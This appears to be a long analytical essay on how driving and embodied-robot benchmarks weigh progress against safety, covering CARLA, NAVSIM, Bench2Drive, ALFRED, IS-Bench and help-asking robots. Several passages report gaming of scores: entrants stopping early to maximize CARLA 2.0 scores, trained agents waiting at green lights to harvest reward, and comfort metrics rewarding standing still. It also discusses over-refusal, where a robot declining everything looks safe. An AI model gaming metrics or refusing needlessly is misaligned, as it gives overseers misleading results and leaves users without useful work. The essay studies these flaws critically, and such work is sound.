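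Time did decide some lower places. In 2024, MLDA_EEE and another team, AIMS, each had five successes, and MLDA_EEE took second place because its average time was 79 seconds and AIMS's was 109. Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because AIMS was the only team to finish the longest course and those runs raised its average. But MLDA_EEE was also faster on the one course that both teams finished, at 72 seconds to 90. The comparison with a human driver, introduced in 2026, adjusts for a course's length but not for how much harder the course is for a robot than for a person.

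The 2025 winner had placed only seventh in simulation, with a score of 0.3558. That year's finals were also more lenient about contact, counting a collision as a failure only if it moved a box, according to Xiao and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest. RRSL's robot brushed boxes in two of its five runs on the first course, but the other three would have been enough for the maximum score there even under a stricter rule.

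Teams still have an incentive to hurry when they are ranked by successes, because only the best three runs on each course count. Once a team has three successes, it can use its remaining runs to try for a faster time, and a crash won't lower its result. The Texas team did this in 2022, and most of its faster runs ended in collisions. In 2023, KUL+FM failed twice on the last course because it was trying to go faster, but its official result was still nine out of nine.

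## How do driving benchmarks weigh progress against safety?

In the simulation round of the BARN Challenge, a robot that touches an obstacle scores zero for that run. Driving benchmarks are often more lenient. On one of the best known, a simulated car can hit a pedestrian, drive on and keep half its points, while a car that hits nothing but drives the whole route very slowly can score lower.

### The CARLA driving score

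CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, on which cars follow set routes through simulated towns. The current rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, give the score for one route as

$$R\times\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. Under the previous rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor instead. The table shows what a car scores if it completes the route with a single infraction.

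| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score in 2.1 | Score in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 | 59 | 60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 | 62.5 | 65 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 | 71 | 70 |
| Taking over 4 minutes to get past a blockage | 0.4 | 71 | 70 |
| Driving slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.4 | 71 or more | 70 or more |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |

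The slow-driving penalty applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route, and it grows with the difference between the car's speed and the traffic's. A car that crawls the whole way can be penalized four times and score 100/2.6, or about 38, while a car that keeps up with traffic and hits one pedestrian scores 50. Crawling the whole way is an extreme case, and a car that slows down only near hazards would lose much less.

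The score penalizes stopping early less than SPL does. A car that stops halfway without an infraction gets 50 points, whereas SPL would give it zero. But the score tightly limits detours, because straying more than 30 metres from the assigned route ends the run.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive uses the same simulator with 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one difficult situation. Its driving score multiplies penalties together, as CARLA's version 2.0 did. Its success rate is the share of routes the car completes in time and without any infraction.

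Bench2Drive differs mainly in how it treats speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the benchmark leaves the speed check out of its driving score and reports it separately as "efficiency". This is the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's, averaged over 20 points along the route. A car can therefore wait for a pedestrian without lowering its driving score, as long as it doesn't run out of time.

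A practical reason for this is that a wait lowers average speed much more on a short route than on a long one. A quarter of a 150-metre route takes less than four seconds at 40 kilometres per hour, so a 10-second wait cuts the average speed over that quarter by about 75%. On a 10-kilometre route, the same wait cuts it by about 4%. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, also left slow-driving penalties out of their short-route tests, because the calculation does not suit short routes.

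The driving score heavily rewards a car for just continuing along its route. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD, two widely cited driving models. The gap in success rate was slightly larger, at 20% for the blind car and 30% for each of the models, but that is a difference of only one route.

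### NAVSIM

NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic. The system under test plans the next four seconds of driving, and the benchmark simulates that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Researchers were still using version 2 in November 2026, as *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) shows. With the weights that *PriorEye* (2026) lists, one scene earns

$$\text{hard checks}\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}$$

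The hard checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. They multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that fails one outright scores zero. A collision can also count as half a failure. The rest of the score is an average of progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two comfort checks ($HC$ and $EC$).

*DriveFuture* (2026) describes the two most heavily weighted terms, progress and time to collision. Progress is the distance the car covers along its route divided by the distance a reference planner could safely have covered, capped at 1. The planner has privileged information about the scene, whereas the car relies on its sensors. Time to collision receives either full credit or zero, and it receives zero if the car comes too close to being on course for a collision at any moment in the four seconds.

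Because these terms have the same weight, a plan loses 31 points out of 100 for making no progress when it could have, and the same for narrowly avoiding a crash. Lane keeping adds a smaller penalty of 12.5 points for hesitation. According to *Drive-JEPA* (2026), it discourages "half-commit" lane changes, in which a car edges towards the next lane without completing the change.

Version 2 also exempts the system from any check that the human driver in the recording failed. This prevents penalties for things the system could not reasonably avoid, but if the human passed dangerously close to someone, the system can do the same or worse without penalty.

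### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and might step out. One car waits, while another drives on and hits the pedestrian if they step out. Both cars otherwise drive perfectly and complete their routes. For NAVSIM, assume the waiting car stands still for all four seconds of the simulation and the reference planner stops only if the pedestrian steps out.

| What happens | CARLA 2.1 | NAVSIM v2 |
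|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stays put, car drives on | 100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian stays put, car waits | 71–100 | 69 |
| Pedestrian steps out, car waits | 71–100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian steps out, car hits them | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out, car just misses them | 100 | 69 |

On NAVSIM, waiting raises the average score only if the chance of a collision is above 24%. Few people would ride in a car that braked for pedestrians only at that level of risk. A collision scores zero, which is only 69 points below the score for an unnecessary wait, and it loses points only in the scene where it happens.

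The threshold is much lower for milder caution. If the car can avoid the collision by slowing down and giving up a tenth of its progress, slowing down raises its expected score whenever the collision risk is above 3%. NAVSIM's averaging therefore penalizes a full stop heavily but a slight slowdown fairly lightly.

On CARLA, whether waiting raises the expected score depends on how much it adds to the slow-driving penalty. If it adds nothing, waiting raises the score at any risk of collision. If it adds a tenth of the maximum penalty, the risk must be above 8% for waiting to score better, and if it adds all of it, above 57%. For a short wait on a long route, the threshold should be near the bottom of this range. Unlike NAVSIM, CARLA also does not penalize a near miss.

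The NAVSIM column covers only the first of two stages. Version 2 also tests the system on simulated follow-up scenes and multiplies the first-stage score by the weighted average of the scores on those scenes. This multiplication heavily penalizes collisions, but it also compounds the penalty for hesitating. A system that waits unnecessarily in both stages gets 69% of 69%, or 47 points.

### When giving up raised the score

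CARLA's version 2.0 had the opposite problem, because a weak driver's score came closer to zero the further it drove. The validation routes averaged more than 10 kilometres, with around 100 hazardous situations on each, and every infraction except mild cases of slow driving multiplied the score by 0.8 or less.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when it pays to stop. If a route is $L$ kilometres long, and a car's infractions multiply its score by $I$ for every kilometre on average, then completing a fraction $x$ of the route earns about

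$$100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

This rises and then falls, peaking at $x=-1/(L\ln I)$. Their own system had an $I$ of about 0.43 on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, so its best stopping point was after 1.18 kilometres. For a car whose only infractions are collisions with other vehicles, stopping early raises the expected score if the car would hit more than about two vehicles, on average, over the full route.

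In one test, the car's target speed was set to zero after 1.5 kilometres. Without this early stop, the driving system completed 69% of the route on average and scored 0.96. With it, the same system completed 11% and scored 5.10, although its driving had not improved.

No good entry on the leaderboard's secret test routes completed more than about 18% of the distance, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, since systems that drive badly also get stuck. But when the CARLA organisers announced version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, they also said that participants were trying to find "the best possible moment to stop" instead of improving their systems.

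Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre. The organisers instead summed the penalties in the denominator. The table compares the old and new scores for a car that hits another vehicle in every tenth of the route.

| Share of route completed | Vehicles hit | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
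| 100% | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, its new score always rises with distance, so this exploit no longer works. However, each further collision now takes away a smaller share of the score than the one before. A car that has completed 90% of its route and hit ten vehicles scores 11.25. If it can finish only by hitting an eleventh, finishing raises its score to 11.5. Under the old rule, finishing this way would have lowered its score.

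A good driver can still gain by stopping early. A car with no infractions after 90% of the route scores higher on average by stopping there if its chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last stretch is above 20%. That seems right, and declining to finish the route is a form of caution. Early stopping was an exploit under the old score because the cars stopped after a set distance, whatever was on the road ahead, and the score rewarded this as much as it would have rewarded stopping for a real danger.

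Bench2Drive's comfort measure also rewards standing still. It divides a run into one-second segments and counts those without harsh acceleration, jerks or turns, so a stationary car always passes. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, which stood still almost half the time, had the two best comfort scores and the two worst driving scores. The measure also contained programming errors that made nearly all real driving count as uncomfortable, but correcting them only reduced the correlation to 0.66. Scoring comfort per metre of road instead of per second reduced it to 0.06.

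*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same pattern in another model, TCP-ctrl. It had the best comfort score in the paper's comparison but succeeded on 7% of routes.

### Do the weights change the ranking?

Researchers have scored several models on Bench2Drive both with a penalty for slow driving, as on CARLA, and without one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results of both kinds. The table shows them side by side, with the second figures for ThinkTwice and DriveAdapter taken from Zimmerlin and colleagues.

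| Model | Slow driving penalized | Slow driving not penalized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.9 | 73.9 | +8.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.8 | 60.0 | +7.2 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.9 | 64.2 | +21.3 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.9 | 62.4 | +22.6 |
| VAD | 39.4 | 42.4 | +2.9 |
| UniAD | 37.7 | 45.8 | +8.1 |

Without the slow-driving penalty, DriveAdapter and ThinkTwice overtake Hydra-MDP, and UniAD overtakes VAD. The second swap could easily be chance, since Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about five points. The jumps of more than 20 points are too large to be chance. But the more lenient protocol also allows more time, and the two sets of results may come from different software versions, so removing the penalty may not account for all of the change. The scores also don't distinguish careful driving from hesitant driving in the slower models.

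Wang and colleagues also compared rankings on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for eight models. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best results of all eight on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Since comfort was nearly perfect for every model, SafeDrive would very probably have come first on a NAVSIM score without the progress term. With that term, it came third. (These are scores from NAVSIM's first version, in which progress and time to collision each make up five twelfths of the average.)

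SafeDrive came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame its caution, which they say triggered penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation doesn't fit their data, because the protocol they used for this comparison leaves those penalties out. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it on Bench2Drive. It may have run out of time or got stuck in traffic, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

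More broadly, they find that progress scores on NAVSIM predict the Bench2Drive driving score better (rank correlation 0.83) than collision scores do (0.45). But all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding at-fault collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with the driving score. They recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for slow driving so that it agrees better with Bench2Drive. That would make sense if Bench2Drive ranked cars correctly, but closer agreement between the two benchmarks is not evidence that slow cars are worse.

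### Training on progress and penalties

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent on a reward that closely follows CARLA's score. At each step, the agent receives the share of the route it has just completed, scaled down if it is breaking a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and deducts a small additional amount. The reward has no term for speed because discounting already makes earlier progress worth more, as it did for the indoor navigators.

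The table compares it with two systems trained on more complicated rewards, Roach and Think2Drive, and with PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules. All four drove routes of 1 to 2 kilometres under CARLA's version 2.0 rules.

| System | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Slow-driving infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| CaRL | 64 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
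| Roach | 22 | 0.45 | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| Think2Drive | 7 | 0.97 | 2.55 | 18.05 |

Although CaRL was trained on progress, it hit far fewer people and vehicles than the other two trained systems, and it was also less often too slow. A collision ended its chance of further progress, so training strongly discouraged collisions. The indoor agents that slid along walls faced no such penalty.

PDM-Lite drove more slowly than CaRL, at 12.5 kilometres per hour compared with 16.4. It had half as many vehicle collisions and scored higher, despite 4.5 times as many slow-driving infractions. A slower driver can therefore score higher on this metric, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because PDM-Lite has advance information about which hazards will appear and CaRL lost points by missing motorway exits.

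Jaeger and colleagues also found that a car can learn to wait unnecessarily because of how it is rewarded. Under Roach's reward, the car earns reward at every moment for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some versions therefore learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red, since standing at a red light was an easy way to collect reward. Many of them stopped doing this later in training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

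### What the time limit does

Some CARLA scenarios can block a car indefinitely, for example with traffic that never leaves a gap. After four minutes the simulator releases the car and applies a penalty that lowers an otherwise perfect score from 100 to 71. A car that forces its way through scores 100 if it succeeds and 59 if it hits another vehicle. If no safe gap appears within the four minutes, forcing a way through gives a better average score than waiting unless the chance of a crash is above 69%.

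Under a harsher limit, a car that takes no action for 180 seconds forfeits the rest of its route. As the rules are written, this happens a minute before the release. Some limit is necessary, because a car that never moves again is useless and may be a danger to others. But under this one, a car that waits motionless at the halfway point would keep 50 points, fewer than the 59 it would get for ramming another vehicle and driving on.

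Time limits can also make a score depend on speed when it has no explicit term for it. Bench2Drive's driving score doesn't include efficiency, yet driving score and efficiency had a correlation of 0.85 across the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested. They attribute this to models that stall or crawl until the benchmark ends their run with the route unfinished. Models that drive better may also score higher on both measures, which could explain part of the correlation. PDM-Lite had the highest efficiency and the highest driving score of the eight.

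Removing speed from the formula is therefore not enough to keep a benchmark from penalizing caution. If a car waits for a pedestrian and moves on before the simulator shuts the run down, the wait doesn't lower its driving score on Bench2Drive, but it can take off up to 29 points on CARLA and up to 31 in a NAVSIM scene. If the car is still waiting when the simulator shuts the run down, it gets no credit for the rest of its route, even on a benchmark that doesn't score speed.

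## What happens to agents that look again, ask for help or check an answer?

Looking again, testing a clue and asking a question all take time, but the information they provide may prevent a later mistake. A score can reflect that benefit only if the mistake would have lowered the score. In embodied question answering, an agent explores a building and then answers questions about what was there. Mistakes in exploring often don't lower the score, because the agent can guess the answer.

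### Correct answers without evidence

*Answering Without Arriving*, from November 2026, measures how much guessing contributes to correct answers. An agent has to find an object, such as a sink, in a simulated house. It then answers multiple-choice questions about things along the reference route, such as which room held the kettle. The test has 200 episodes and 800 questions. The researchers asked one small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the same questions each time but varied the input it could use to answer them.

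| What the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer choices only | 39.0% |
| Question, choices and the name of the target's room, but no images | 45.4% |
| Question, choices and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Question, choices and images from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |

The exploring agent never reached its target in 200 episodes and travelled about a metre on average. It answered no better than the same model without images; random guessing would get 33.0%. A reader could not tell from its accuracy alone that it had barely explored.

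The replay shows that the route contained useful evidence, but probably overstates how much. About 40% of the improvement over the exploring agent comes from questions about how many rooms the robot entered. For 69 of these 116 questions, the number of images supplied equals the correct answer, so the model could have scored well by counting images.

The benchmark's limit of three times the reference run allows about 120 actions on average, but the exploring agent used only 12. A stricter rule ended 172 of its 200 runs by treating the agent as stuck after eight consecutive steps without a change of position. Turning the camera doesn't change the agent's position, so an agent that tries to look all the way round at 30 degrees per turn gets through only 240 degrees before the run ends. SPL, by contrast, doesn't penalize turning on the spot.

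The researchers acknowledge this problem, but the results don't show how many of the 172 runs the rule cut short unfairly. The model chose each action from the current image alone, with no record of earlier actions, so it could have kept turning left and right without learning anything. Ending such a run is reasonable, but the rule would also end one in which the agent was turning to get a useful look around.

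A budget without this rule leaves more room for checking. In *RoboQuest* (2026), robots search rooms and inspect objects, and the benchmark computes progress from the state of the scene when the robot submits its work or the budget runs out. The formula doesn't include time or distance, so a robot can open one more drawer without lowering its score if it still finishes within the budget.

### Shifted SPL

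Gordon, Fox and Farhadi (2019) had already noticed in *What Should I Do Now?* that SPL suits question answering badly, because an agent that answers without moving has a path length of zero and gets full efficiency credit for every correct guess. With the accuracies in the table above, a model that answered immediately without images would score 0.454. An agent that explored and answered 57.4% of questions correctly would outscore it only if its path was less than 26% longer than the reference.

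Their alternative, shifted SPL, is

$$\text{SSPL}=\frac{\mu-b}{1-b}\times\text{SPL}$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of a baseline that must answer at once. An agent that does no better than the baseline scores zero, however short its path.

This correction also makes shifted SPL penalize checking less, because accuracy counts twice, once inside SPL and once in the fraction. Suppose the baseline gets 45% right, and checking raises an agent's accuracy from 55% to 65%. The agent's path can then be up to 18% longer without lowering its SPL, and up to 136% longer without lowering its shifted SPL, because its lead over the baseline has also doubled, from 10 points to 20.

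A hastier agent can still rank first. Gordon and colleagues compared a planner alone, which tends to ignore parts of the room it hasn't seen, with a system that combines the planner with learned exploration. One task was to answer questions about a kitchen, and the other was to fetch an object and put it somewhere. The action counts include turns and drawer openings.

| Task | System | Success | Average actions | SSPL |
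|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Planner alone | 56.9% | 139 | 0.105 |
| Answering questions | With exploration | 66.0% | 358 | 0.086 |
| Moving objects | Planner alone | 11.4% | 106 | 0.059 |
| Moving objects | With exploration | 46.0% | 428 | 0.189 |

On the questions, exploring added 9 points of accuracy but took 2.6 times as many actions, so the less accurate system ranks higher when accuracy is weighted by efficiency. Exploring helped much more on the object task, because an agent can't succeed there by guessing. The planner alone treated a task as impossible if it had not yet seen any place where the object could be, and exploration quadrupled the success rate.

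Gordon and colleagues report that their system sometimes kept exploring when it could already have answered, mostly on counting questions. But an agent that has found two mugs can't be sure there isn't a third until it has checked every cupboard, so these searches are hard to classify as wasted.

More recent work suggests that looking again can help without much extra searching. *EMHO* (2026) changes the program that controls a navigation agent so that it compares successive images to check whether the agent is making progress, and plans fewer movements at a time so that the agent looks again sooner. The share of steps without progress fell from 35% to 26%, and the share of episodes ending within a metre of the target rose from 67% to 77%. If ending within a metre counted as success, SPL would rise as long as the new paths were less than 15% longer. The program changed in several ways at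 once, so the improvement may not all come from looking again.

### Backtracking in an escape room

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, tested AI models in simulated escape rooms. On the easiest level, the agent only has to find the door and open it. On harder levels, it first has to find clues, such as a recorder that plays a password. One of their measures is the monotonic progress ratio,

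$$R=\frac{n}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $n$ is how many of them bring the agent closer to the exit in a straight line. Its purpose is to measure hesitation and backtracking.

The ratio treats a step spent looking the same as a step in the wrong direction. Suppose the door is six steps away. One agent turns six times to find it and then walks straight there, so half its steps count as progress and it scores 0.50. Another guesses the wrong direction, walks three steps, turns round in one step and walks nine steps to the door. Nine of its 13 steps count as progress, so it scores 0.69, although it walked twice as far as the first agent. SPL would reverse the ranking, giving the first agent 1.0 and the second 0.5.

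The ratio also doesn't account for whether the agent escapes. On a harder level, an agent that walks straight to a locked door scores 1 up to that point, while one that first fetches a password from the other side of the room scores less. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ratio only on the easiest level, as one of nine measures of how agents move. On that level, they compared the same rooms with and without a sound coming from the exit, and the sound improved nearly all nine measures in more than 60% of trials. In such a comparison, a higher ratio is reasonable evidence that agents needed less searching, but it doesn't show whether the searching they did was worthwhile.

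Another measure in the same benchmark penalizes delay more directly. On some levels, a password appears for only 20 seconds. The agent's score for finding it is 1 minus the fraction of the 20 seconds it used, or zero if it finds nothing. The simulated body turns at 60 degrees per second, so a full turn to look around takes 6 seconds and lowers the score by 0.3. A password found after 12 seconds opens the door just as well as one found after 6, although speed does matter when a clue is about to disappear.

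The benchmark also includes false clues, which test whether agents check what they hear. The GPT-4o agent played a false recording in 14 of 22 rooms and acted on it every time. Gemini 3 Pro played false recordings in nine rooms and acted on them in two. Yet the GPT-4o agent escaped from 15 rooms and Gemini from 14, apparently because entering a wrong password only wastes steps. Gemini needed fewer steps on average, so a score that also rewarded efficiency would probably have favoured the model that was fooled less often.

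### Household tasks and the expert's route

*ALFRED* (2019) is a benchmark in which agents follow written instructions for household tasks, such as putting a hot slice of potato on the counter. It reports plain success and a path-weighted version,

$$p_s=s\times\frac{L^*}{\max(L^*,\hat L)},$$

where $s$ is the unweighted score, $\hat L$ is the number of actions the agent took and $L^*$ is the number in an expert demonstration. A planning program produced the demonstrations with full knowledge of the room, so the expert never has to search.

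Five people attempted 20 tasks each, controlling the simulated body by keyboard and mouse after some practice. They completed 91.0% of the tasks and had a weighted score of 85.8%, so their successful runs earned about 94% of full credit. Searching therefore only slightly lowered the scores of people familiar with kitchens.

ALFRED penalizes contact more strictly than SPL does. An episode ends after more than ten failed actions, including bumps into walls. The first ten bumps each use up an action but don't otherwise lower the score.

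The weighted score is also less influential than SPL in navigation. *One Step at a Time* (2022) notes that the ALFRED leaderboard ranked agents mainly by plain success in unfamiliar rooms. Papers still report the weighted scores, as *PokeGym* (2026) does for partial task completion.

A safety step outside the assigned task can only lower an ALFRED score. Success depends on the objects' final positions and states. If the demonstration has 50 actions and the agent adds five to take a phone out of the sink before washing a knife, its weighted score falls to 50/55, or 0.91.

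*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards like this phone to ALFRED's kitchens and provides new demonstrations that deal with them. With a 55-action demonstration as the reference, removing the phone would no longer lower a path-weighted score. But leaving it there wouldn't lower the score either, because an agent that completes the task in fewer actions than the reference also gets full credit. The benchmark therefore has to check separately that the agent dealt with the hazard.

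Torres-Fonseca and colleagues' results also show that scoring is only part of the problem. They asked eleven models to identify hazards and, separately, to choose the action that would remove them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 92.5% of hazards from a written description of the scene, but chose the right action in only 60.1% of cases. With images alone, the figures were 52.5% and 33.1%. They tested this model on only 100 examples because of the expense. The experiment did not reward speed, so the models' failures had some other cause.

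Simulators can also make checking look useless. If every action works as intended, an agent that checks whether it is still holding a key will always find that it is. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) therefore adds 17 kinds of disturbance to household tasks to test whether agents notice when an earlier step has been undone.

### Safety steps in the right order

Some precautions are useless if they come too late. If an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the plate ends up clean, but the apple has already touched the dirt. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, and attaches each safety condition to a particular action. It checks some conditions just before the action, such as whether the plate is clean, and others afterwards, such as whether the agent has turned off the stove it used.

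A task counts as a safe success only if the agent reaches the goal and meets every safety condition its actions trigger. Neither this measure nor plain success depends on how many steps the agent takes.

Lu and colleagues first gave models a general reminder to consider hazards, then told them to list the risks before planning. Each cell below gives the percentages for these two prompts, in that order. For conditions checked before an action, the last column gives the share that the agent met in time.

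| Model | Success | Safe success | Precautions taken in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 → 53.8 | 33.8 → 33.8 | 16.7 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 → 75.0 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 30.3 → 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 → 67.5 | 33.8 → 40.0 | 21.9 → 32.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 → 56.3 | 38.8 → 33.8 | 23.5 → 51.7 |

When the four models listed the risks first, they all took more precautions but completed fewer tasks, so plain success fell for every model. Safe success rose for both Gemini models, stayed the same for GPT-4o and fell for Claude. The fall in plain success was partly a real loss of competence, since GPT-4o and Claude failed many more tasks without completing any more of them safely.

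Measuring precautions alone would also be misleading, because an agent that does very little triggers few risks. When the researchers gave models the exact safety conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met every advance condition it triggered but completed less than 2% of the tasks. Safe success avoids this problem. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same combined condition on tasks from IS-Bench.

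These four models date from 2024 and 2025. The conflict between safety and completion may depend on a model's ability. *SENTINEL* (2025) compares models with and without safety rules in their prompts. With the rules, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.7% to 59.2%, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 22.9% to 30.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 all did worse on both measures with the rules. Following extra rules seems to interfere with planning in some models, which would lower their scores under any metric that counts success.

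### Asking a person

An agent that is unsure what to do can also ask a person for help. KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help*, keeps every plan that the language model rates above a confidence threshold, and asks for help if more than one remains. To set the threshold, the researchers collect about 400 example situations and record the model's confidence in the correct plan in each one. They choose a threshold low enough that the correct plan would usually have passed.

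This gives what statisticians call a coverage guarantee,

$$P(y\in C)\geq 1-\epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct plan, $C$ is the set of plans the robot keeps and $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user accepts. With $\epsilon=0.15$, the set contains the correct plan at least 85% of the time. If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the plan, it also completes at least 85% of its tasks. The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the examples, but it holds even for a badly calibrated model. Such a model simply has to ask more often. In a test without a physical robot, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases to reach the same planning success that PaLM-2L reached with 67%.

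A robot could meet the guarantee just by asking for help every time, so the researchers report how often it asks as well as how often it succeeds. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with Simple Set, which uses the model's confidence without calibrating it. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Method | Sorting food: success | Trials with a question | Kitchen tasks: success | Trials with a question |
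|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 100% | 75% | 81% |
| KnowNo | 74% | 92% | 76% | 67% |

Asking raised success by 25 points in the kitchen and 36 points in the sorting task. KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set and succeeded about as often, but it still asked in most trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot given clearer ones would probably ask less.

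The guarantee also treats all errors alike. One kitchen instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. A 15% error rate could consist of harmless mix-ups or of dangerous ones, such as microwaving the metal bowl.

### What a 15-second question costs

Suppose the robot in the earlier 10-metre run, which takes 40 seconds at best, spends 15 seconds asking which room to go to. The table also includes a robot that receives a dangerous request, such as delivering a pan of burning oil to another room.

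| What the robot does | Success | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the right room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses the wrong room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then goes to the right room | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Carries out the dangerous request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines the dangerous request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the question doesn't lower success rate or SPL, but it lowers SCT to 40/55. If the answer removes all doubt, asking raises expected SCT only when the robot would otherwise have more than a 27% chance of failing. For a run whose fastest possible time is 100 seconds, the threshold is 13%.

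Asking for help in 67% of trials would have raised the SCT of KnowNo's kitchen robot from 0.51 to about 0.62, if each task had taken 40 seconds and each question 15. With the same timings, asking before every run would lower the SCT of a robot that already succeeds 90% of the time to 0.73 at best. To benefit, that robot would have to ask only when it is most likely to be wrong.

None of the three scores counts the time a person spends helping the robot. Under success rate and SPL, a robot can ask about everything without lowering its score, even though constant questions would annoy its owner. SCT discourages needless questions only by counting the robot's delay, so it gives the same score whether the robot spends 15 seconds interrupting someone or standing still. A separate help rate, like KnowNo's, distinguishes these two cases.

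### When declining is the right answer

A robot that declines a task scores zero on it because all three metrics give credit only for reaching the goal. If 10 of 100 tasks are dangerous, a robot that declines those and completes the rest perfectly scores 0.90, while one that completes all 100 perfectly scores 1.00.

*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) separates outcomes that a success rate combines. It sorts them into four categories by whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything hazardous. A robot that declines to carry burning oil counts as a safe failure, while one that spills it on the way counts as an unsafe failure. However, a robot that gets lost without causing harm is also a safe failure. To give credit for declining, a benchmark has to specify in advance which requests agents should refuse, and include harmless requests so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

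*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents on SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 household tasks, rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. Path-weighted scores are unlikely to be the main cause of this low rate, since many such agents run on general-purpose language models that were not trained on SPL. But a laboratory choosing between two of these agents by SPL would have no reason to prefer the one that refuses hazardous instructions.

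## When is slowness itself a danger?

A robot that never moves would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only collisions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* makes this point about models that refuse every task, and treats the success rate as necessary to balance measures of safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, divides harmless failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions, because a robot that often refuses may be safe but useless in practice. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends that benchmarks reward robots for finding and removing hazards without encouraging needless delay.

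This is a reason to measure success, but not to weight it by speed, since a robot that never moves already scores zero on plain success rate. Weighting by speed makes sense only if a slow success is worse than a quick one. Often a slow success is just inconvenient or uses more battery. Slowness becomes a safety problem if a stationary robot gets in people's way, or if the situation changes while the robot is still deciding.

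### Robots that freeze in crowds

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. In Trautman's definition (*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, 2013), once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

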